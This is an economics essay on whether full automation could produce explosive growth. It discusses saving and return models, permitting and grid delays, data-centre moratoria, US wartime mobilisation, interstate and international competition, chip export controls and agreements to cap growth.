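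Binder's two growth rates require people to reinvest 54–60% of the output available for investment or consumption. Some East Asian countries have saved only about 40%, but for much lower returns, and owners of automated industry might be richer and more willing to save than the average household. Rivalry between countries could also push saving up. At a maximum growth rate of 0.8 per year, a country that reinvested everything would be more than twice as large after two years as one that started at the same size and reinvested half.

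### Hanson on the supply of capital

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) combines the same theory of saving with the supply of investment projects. Investors fund the best projects first, so the market return depends on the worst project they fund. Hanson also assumes that investors keep only half the benefit of their projects, because other people copy their ideas. With impatience of 3% a year, an aversion of 1 and population growth of 1.4%, his equations give the following results.

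| Share of capital used to make more capital | Total return on the worst project, per year | Growth of consumption per person, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 2% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

The savings share can't pass 50% in this model. While it is well below that, better technology mostly leads people to save more, and returns hardly change. Close to the limit, saving can't rise much further, so better technology raises returns and growth instead. Hanson calculated that the world had gone from 13% of the way to the limit in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and that the trend would reach it around 2150. That date is uncertain because the 1750 figure relies on a very crude estimate from two countries.

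His conditions for getting there sooner are more useful. Investments must benefit other people on balance, and saving must stay close to the limit. The hardest condition to meet is that a new technology must greatly raise the return on the worst project that still gets funded. A technology that makes only some projects very profitable won't be enough, because investors race to be first and use up the extra profit by starting too early or spending too much. Even free electricity generation would change little at first, since consumers pay mostly for delivery.

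No technology had met that condition when Hanson wrote. Full automation probably would meet it, because almost every project needs labour, and in Binder's calculations building one more round of ordinary mines and factories returns well over 50% a year. Partial automation would leave many projects limited by the same scarce workers, which is the weak-link problem.

### Who would buy the output

If machines replaced most workers, total income would still be enough to buy what the machines made, because whatever a buyer pays for output becomes someone's income. Sales could fall short if the people receiving that income hoarded it, but they would have little reason to when new factories returned 50% a year. Much of the output would also be machinery, which other factories would buy.

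Workers would have a harder time. In Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case, capital's share of income rises to 100%, so people without property would depend on transfers. Jones points out that there would be far more to redistribute. If output doubled every two years for a decade, a 10% tax on it would then raise more than three times today's total output.

The years before that could be difficult, because competition for funds would raise interest rates for everyone. At a 60% rate, interest on a $300,000 house would be $180,000 a year. Builders would stop putting up ordinary homes, and families who had to refinance a mortgage could lose their homes. In Binder's model, electricity output takes four to five years to double for the first time, so wages could fall and interest rates could rise sharply well before there was much extra output to share.

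## Permits, regulation and competition between states

People who expect to lose from fast growth can sue, strike, or vote for politicians who promise to stop it. Governments also limit growth without meaning to, because builders need permits, safety approvals and grid connections, which all take time.

Regulation can delay, slow or prevent fast growth. A one-year pause on new factories delays growth by a year but doesn't change its later speed. A rule that makes every new factory wait a year slows growth, because each doubling needs new factories. Preventing fast growth takes a lasting ban or cap that covers everywhere the growth could happen.

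### What a fixed delay costs

During a four-year approval process, an economy that doubles every 20 years grows by 15%, while one that doubled every year would grow 16-fold. If electricity demand grew equally fast, a power station designed to meet all demand at the time of application would meet only a sixteenth of demand when it was approved.

How much the wait for a permit slows growth depends on what builders do in the meantime. In the worst case, they set aside everything a project needs on the day they apply, and those resources sit idle until the approval arrives. The formula for construction lags, g = a exp(−gT), then applies to approvals too.

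| Approval time | A 20-year doubling becomes | A one-year doubling becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 4 years | 22.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 years | 26.1 years | 4.6 years |

A four-year approval process has little effect on the slow economy, but it cuts the fast economy's growth to 29% a year, just under the threshold for explosive growth.

In the best case, builders apply years ahead and commit almost no resources until they have permission, so the wait for approval doesn't slow steady growth. But if approval took four years and capacity doubled every year, regulators would always be reviewing plans for 15 times as much capacity as already existed.

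Data-centre developers already behave more like the best case. Nieboer (2026), in *Election Aftershocks*, estimates that a developer spends less than $1 million per megawatt before construction, while leaving delivered chips without power for a year costs $8.4–14.7 million per megawatt. Developers therefore hold land for about 272 gigawatts (GW) of possible capacity, and they may never build on much of that land.

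According to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, his estimate of yearly doubling allows for heavy regulation. It does include the cost of complying with rules, since the 2017 accounts include things like pollution-control equipment. But it assumes an average lag of six months for buildings, so it doesn't account for long waits such as a four-year approval.

Some delays are short by present standards but would matter at the fastest growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the first Covid vaccine in the United States. A key meeting on its approval took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Fifteen days is about one doubling time for Binder's lightweight solar system. Shortening a notice period like that would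 require a change to the rule, because faster reviewers wouldn't help.

### How long approvals take now

The next table gives recent figures for electricity, the slowest important industry in Binder's model. The American figure comes from Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), the EU figures from the European Parliament's *Acceleration of permit-granting procedures* (2025), and the range for rich countries from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Yuan and Zheng's *Construction of major UHV project gets underway* (2025) describes the Chinese line.

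| Place | Project | Time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Power plant, from joining the grid queue to operation | Median 4.8 years in early 2026, 5.5 in 2025 |
| European Union | Power line, whole project | About 10 years, over half of it for permits |
| European Union | Permits for renewable power | Up to 9 years |
| Rich countries | New power line | 4 to 8 years |
| China | 700 km line, construction only | 1 to 2 years, as planned |

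The Chinese figure leaves out planning and approval, so it exaggerates the gap. Still, China does finish such lines, and Sxcoal reports that one more than 1,000 km long began operating in June 2026.

Large electricity users have to wait for grid connections, as power plants do. In the Netherlands, a large new user such as a data centre can wait ten years, and Dublin's grid operator has stopped making agreements with data centres until 2028, according to Latitude Media.

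Permits are the main cause of delay for power lines, especially in rich countries, but waiting for equipment is becoming a second one. The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) found that buyers wait two to three years for cables and up to four years for large transformers, almost twice as long as in 2021. Even if permits came faster, many projects would still have to wait for parts.

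Data Centre Magazine's *IEA Warns Grids Must Scale for Data Centre Surge* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, and that regulatory reform and new grid technology could allow up to 1,600 GW of them to connect in the near term. American reforms already seem to be helping. Projects that dropped out of the queue in early 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, down from 40 months in 2024, so developers find out sooner which projects won't work.

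The EU may also set a limit of two years for decisions on grid permits, or three in exceptional cases. If officials missed the deadline, the project would count as approved, although Philip Lee, an Irish law firm, notes that this wouldn't apply to environmental decisions. Two years would be a large improvement on more than five, but an economy that doubled every year would still quadruple in that time.

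Mines take longer still. In 2024 S&P Global, a data company, put the average time from discovery to production in the United States at 29 years, though that includes exploration and waiting for better prices. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took ten months, while its factory in Germany took about two years and stood largely finished for months before it received final environmental approval in March 2022.

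### How far urgent demand shortens the wait

AI companies have more money and more reason to hurry than almost any earlier builders, so data centres are a good test of whether demand can overcome these delays. So far, demand has mostly led developers to work around the delays. American data-centre capacity under construction rose by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). To avoid the grid queue, many developers plan to burn gas on site. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* used satellite tracking and found many of these plants still at an early stage.

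Public opposition has grown along with the construction. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period. In November's elections, limits on data centres won 44 of 45 local votes. Nieboer puts median support at about 77% both in counties that had voted for Donald Trump and in those that had voted for Kamala Harris.

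States have also begun to impose or consider pauses on new data centres. In July, New York announced a pause of up to a year on large ones (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). New Mexico's legislators are considering an 18-month pause, though when four legislators first proposed a pause in July, others in the legislature called it "dead on arrival" (KRWG, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026). Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. He stresses that these are not bans and that most would end once new rules are in place.

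The pauses may have little effect on total capacity. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that developers will add 121 GW between 2027 and 2030. A new pause in Texas until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW of this. If the pauses lasted another year, the United States would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Slow construction has a much larger effect, since it already delays nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027–28 past its planned year.

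ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) is more pessimistic and predicts a sharp slowdown in new construction from 2027. Rystad's forecast is easier to check because it gives the amount of capacity each pause would affect. But the pauses have a small effect in that forecast mainly because only 16% of the capacity Rystad expects still needs approval. If capacity doubled every year, most of the capacity the country needed in four years would still be awaiting approval, and a pause of the same length would delay much more capacity.

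### Wartime mobilisation in the United States

The Second World War shows what a rich country can do when its government treats speed as a matter of survival. The economist Raymond Goldsmith estimated the output of weapons and other combat equipment in constant prices. The growth figures come from the official national accounts.

| Year | Growth of real GDP | Combat munitions, billions of 1944 dollars |
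|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 9% | 1.5 |
| 1941 | 18% | 4.5 |
| 1942 | 19% | 20 |
| 1943 | 17% | 38 |
| 1944 | 8% | 42 |

Munitions output grew 28-fold in four years, doubling every ten months. Total output grew by only 77%, so even this effort did not double it in four years, and its growth never came near 30% a year.

The US government paid for most of the new arms plants, rationed steel, copper and aluminium among producers, and stopped the manufacture of civilian cars in February 1942. Military spending rose from about 2% of GDP to more than 40%. Households' share of spending fell from 69% to 48%, but the economy had grown so much that they consumed slightly more in total than before the war.

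Growth slowed because the country ran out of available workers. Unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to about 1% in 1944, and by then women, teenagers and retired workers had joined the workforce. The armed forces also had most of the equipment they needed and had started to cut orders. The end of the war removed the reason for the effort, and output fell by about 12% in 1946.

The American wartime record suggests that a determined government can bypass most approvals and change what an economy makes within two or three years. It is weaker evidence about how fast a whole economy can grow, because much of the increase in output came from idle workers and converted car factories. Full automation would remove the shortage of workers that ended the boom. But Americans accepted rationing and controls because most of them supported the war, and peacetime voters may not accept as much for the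 sake of growth.

### How automation spreads through firms

New methods usually take a long time to reach most businesses. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but by 1920 the motors supplied only about half of factories' mechanical power, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit.

Binder expects AI workers to spread faster, because hiring one would be more like hiring a skilled person than installing a new machine. He adds that businesses and consumers have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. He thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

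This is probably right if automated firms can compete freely. Suppose they start with 1% of output and double their production every year, while all other firms stay the same size and do not automate. The automated firms would produce half of all output in under seven years. Old firms would not have to change how they work, because new ones would outgrow them.

Workers and governments can restrict that competition. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a strike by American dockworkers that won protection against fully automated equipment, but not a total ban on automation. Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and gained limits on the use of AI in scripts. Senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and lorries.

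Strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Binder thinks factories may need more human workers in the early years of the transition to robots. Workers would then have unusual power to slow automation, but they would lose most of it as robots replaced them. Voters could keep their power for longer, if governments that no longer needed their taxes still answered to them.

Evidence on how much ordinary regulation slows growth is mixed. *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth* estimates that 10% more restrictions reduce a typical American state's growth by about one-seventh. The estimate relies on comparing older and younger states, which also differ in many other ways. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, found that the growth of federal regulation couldn't explain the long decline in the country's economic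 dynamism. Even if the one-seventh reduction applied to an automated economy, it would lengthen a one-year doubling time only to 14 months.

### The argument that restraint must fail

Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but thinks stopping it entirely would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move next door. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from buying or developing the technology. The temptation would never go away, and he concludes that someone would give in to it.

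If two countries of the same size both double their output every year, one with a two-year head start will have four times the output of the other. A country that doubled its output every year could overtake a rival 100 times its size in about seven years if the rival grew by 3% a year.

These figures describe economies already growing at full speed. If the first doubling takes four years, a two-year head start raises output by only 41% by the time it ends. If, as Binder assumes, the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two and each later one takes 14 months, the small country would need about twelve years to overtake its rival instead of seven. Other governments would see this coming and have time to respond.

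Competition between American states hasn't always worked as the argument predicts. Konisky found little evidence of a race to the bottom in environmental rules, even among the states that should have been most vulnerable to one. *The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson, 2025) questions the wider assumption that competition drives states' rules to extremes. Texas has more planned data-centre capacity than any other state, but its voters elected a governor who promised a pause.

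Some projects do move. ABI Research expects large AI training centres to go to remote sites, federal land, Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. The states in Konisky's study were also competing over small gains. A state that gave up yearly doubling would lose far more than one that kept a strict limit on air pollution, so the evidence on ordinary regulation can't settle whether states would keep rules that held back such fast growth.

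### Control of key equipment

A country that permits rapid automation also needs the machines to carry it out. As Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out, no country can make everything that fast growth requires, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. If those countries agreed to withhold chips and chip-making equipment, a small state could not automate its economy quickly. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, and in 2026 it briefly controlled exports of an AI model.

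Such a blockade might not last against a large country. In Forethought's illustration, breaking off trade cuts the country's output to a third, but if output then doubled every year, it would recover in 19 months. Ideas are also harder to contain than machines. Forethought notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

Copying weakens both the competition argument and the blockade. A cautious country could let others do the difficult research, copy what worked and catch up, much as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Forethought also expects AI companies to sell their services abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, an American AI system might direct German workers to build robots in German factories. The leading country's advantage in physical output could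 then be much smaller than its advantage in AI.

Countries also have reason to hesitate before joining a group that tries to leave everyone else behind, because some members could later do the same to the others. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a group and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against it. Forethought doesn't find the objection decisive, since a shared ideology or a single strong government could hold the winning group together.

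### Agreements to hold back

History gives some hope that states can agree on limits, even on weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The 1922 naval treaty stopped most battleship building by the leading powers for over a decade, until Japan withdrew. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

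In agreements between states, it seems to matter a great deal whether governments can detect cheating. Battleships are harder to hide than germs in a laboratory, and a rapidly growing industrial economy is more like a battleship because it needs power stations, mines and factories that satellites can photograph. A cap on energy use or heavy industry might therefore be easier to verify than a ban on AI research.

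Shared dangers could make such a cap attractive. Rivals might all fear losing control of the machines, waste heat after eight to ten doublings, or war. If a two-year lead would eventually give one country four times the output of another, the second has a strong reason to attack or blockade the first before the gap opens, and the first has a reason to accept limits to avoid that. Forethought leaves military intervention out of its analysis, which makes outgrowing the rest of the world look easier than it would be.

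A deal between a few powers could delay fast growth for years. To prevent it permanently, the deal would have to outlast changes of government and keep working as chips and robots became cheaper and more countries learned to make them. Binder therefore has good reason to doubt that a deal could prevent fast growth forever.

### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill also discuss the possibility that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in industrial growth, and could build more than their rivals even if they lose the race to advanced AI. China's record on power lines is the obvious evidence. It built about a third of the 1.5 million kilometres added worldwide in ten years, according to EUCI, an energy-training company. Heins, in *IEA*, quotes an older finding by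 the agency that lines take much less time in China than in rich countries, mainly because decisions are centralised.

But the same finding applies to India, a democracy. EUCI reports that India expanded its network by 70% in the decade and Brazil expanded its own by half. The United States also built quickly in the 1940s while continuing to hold elections. Fast construction may therefore depend more on rising demand and on who has the authority to approve a route than on whether a country holds elections.
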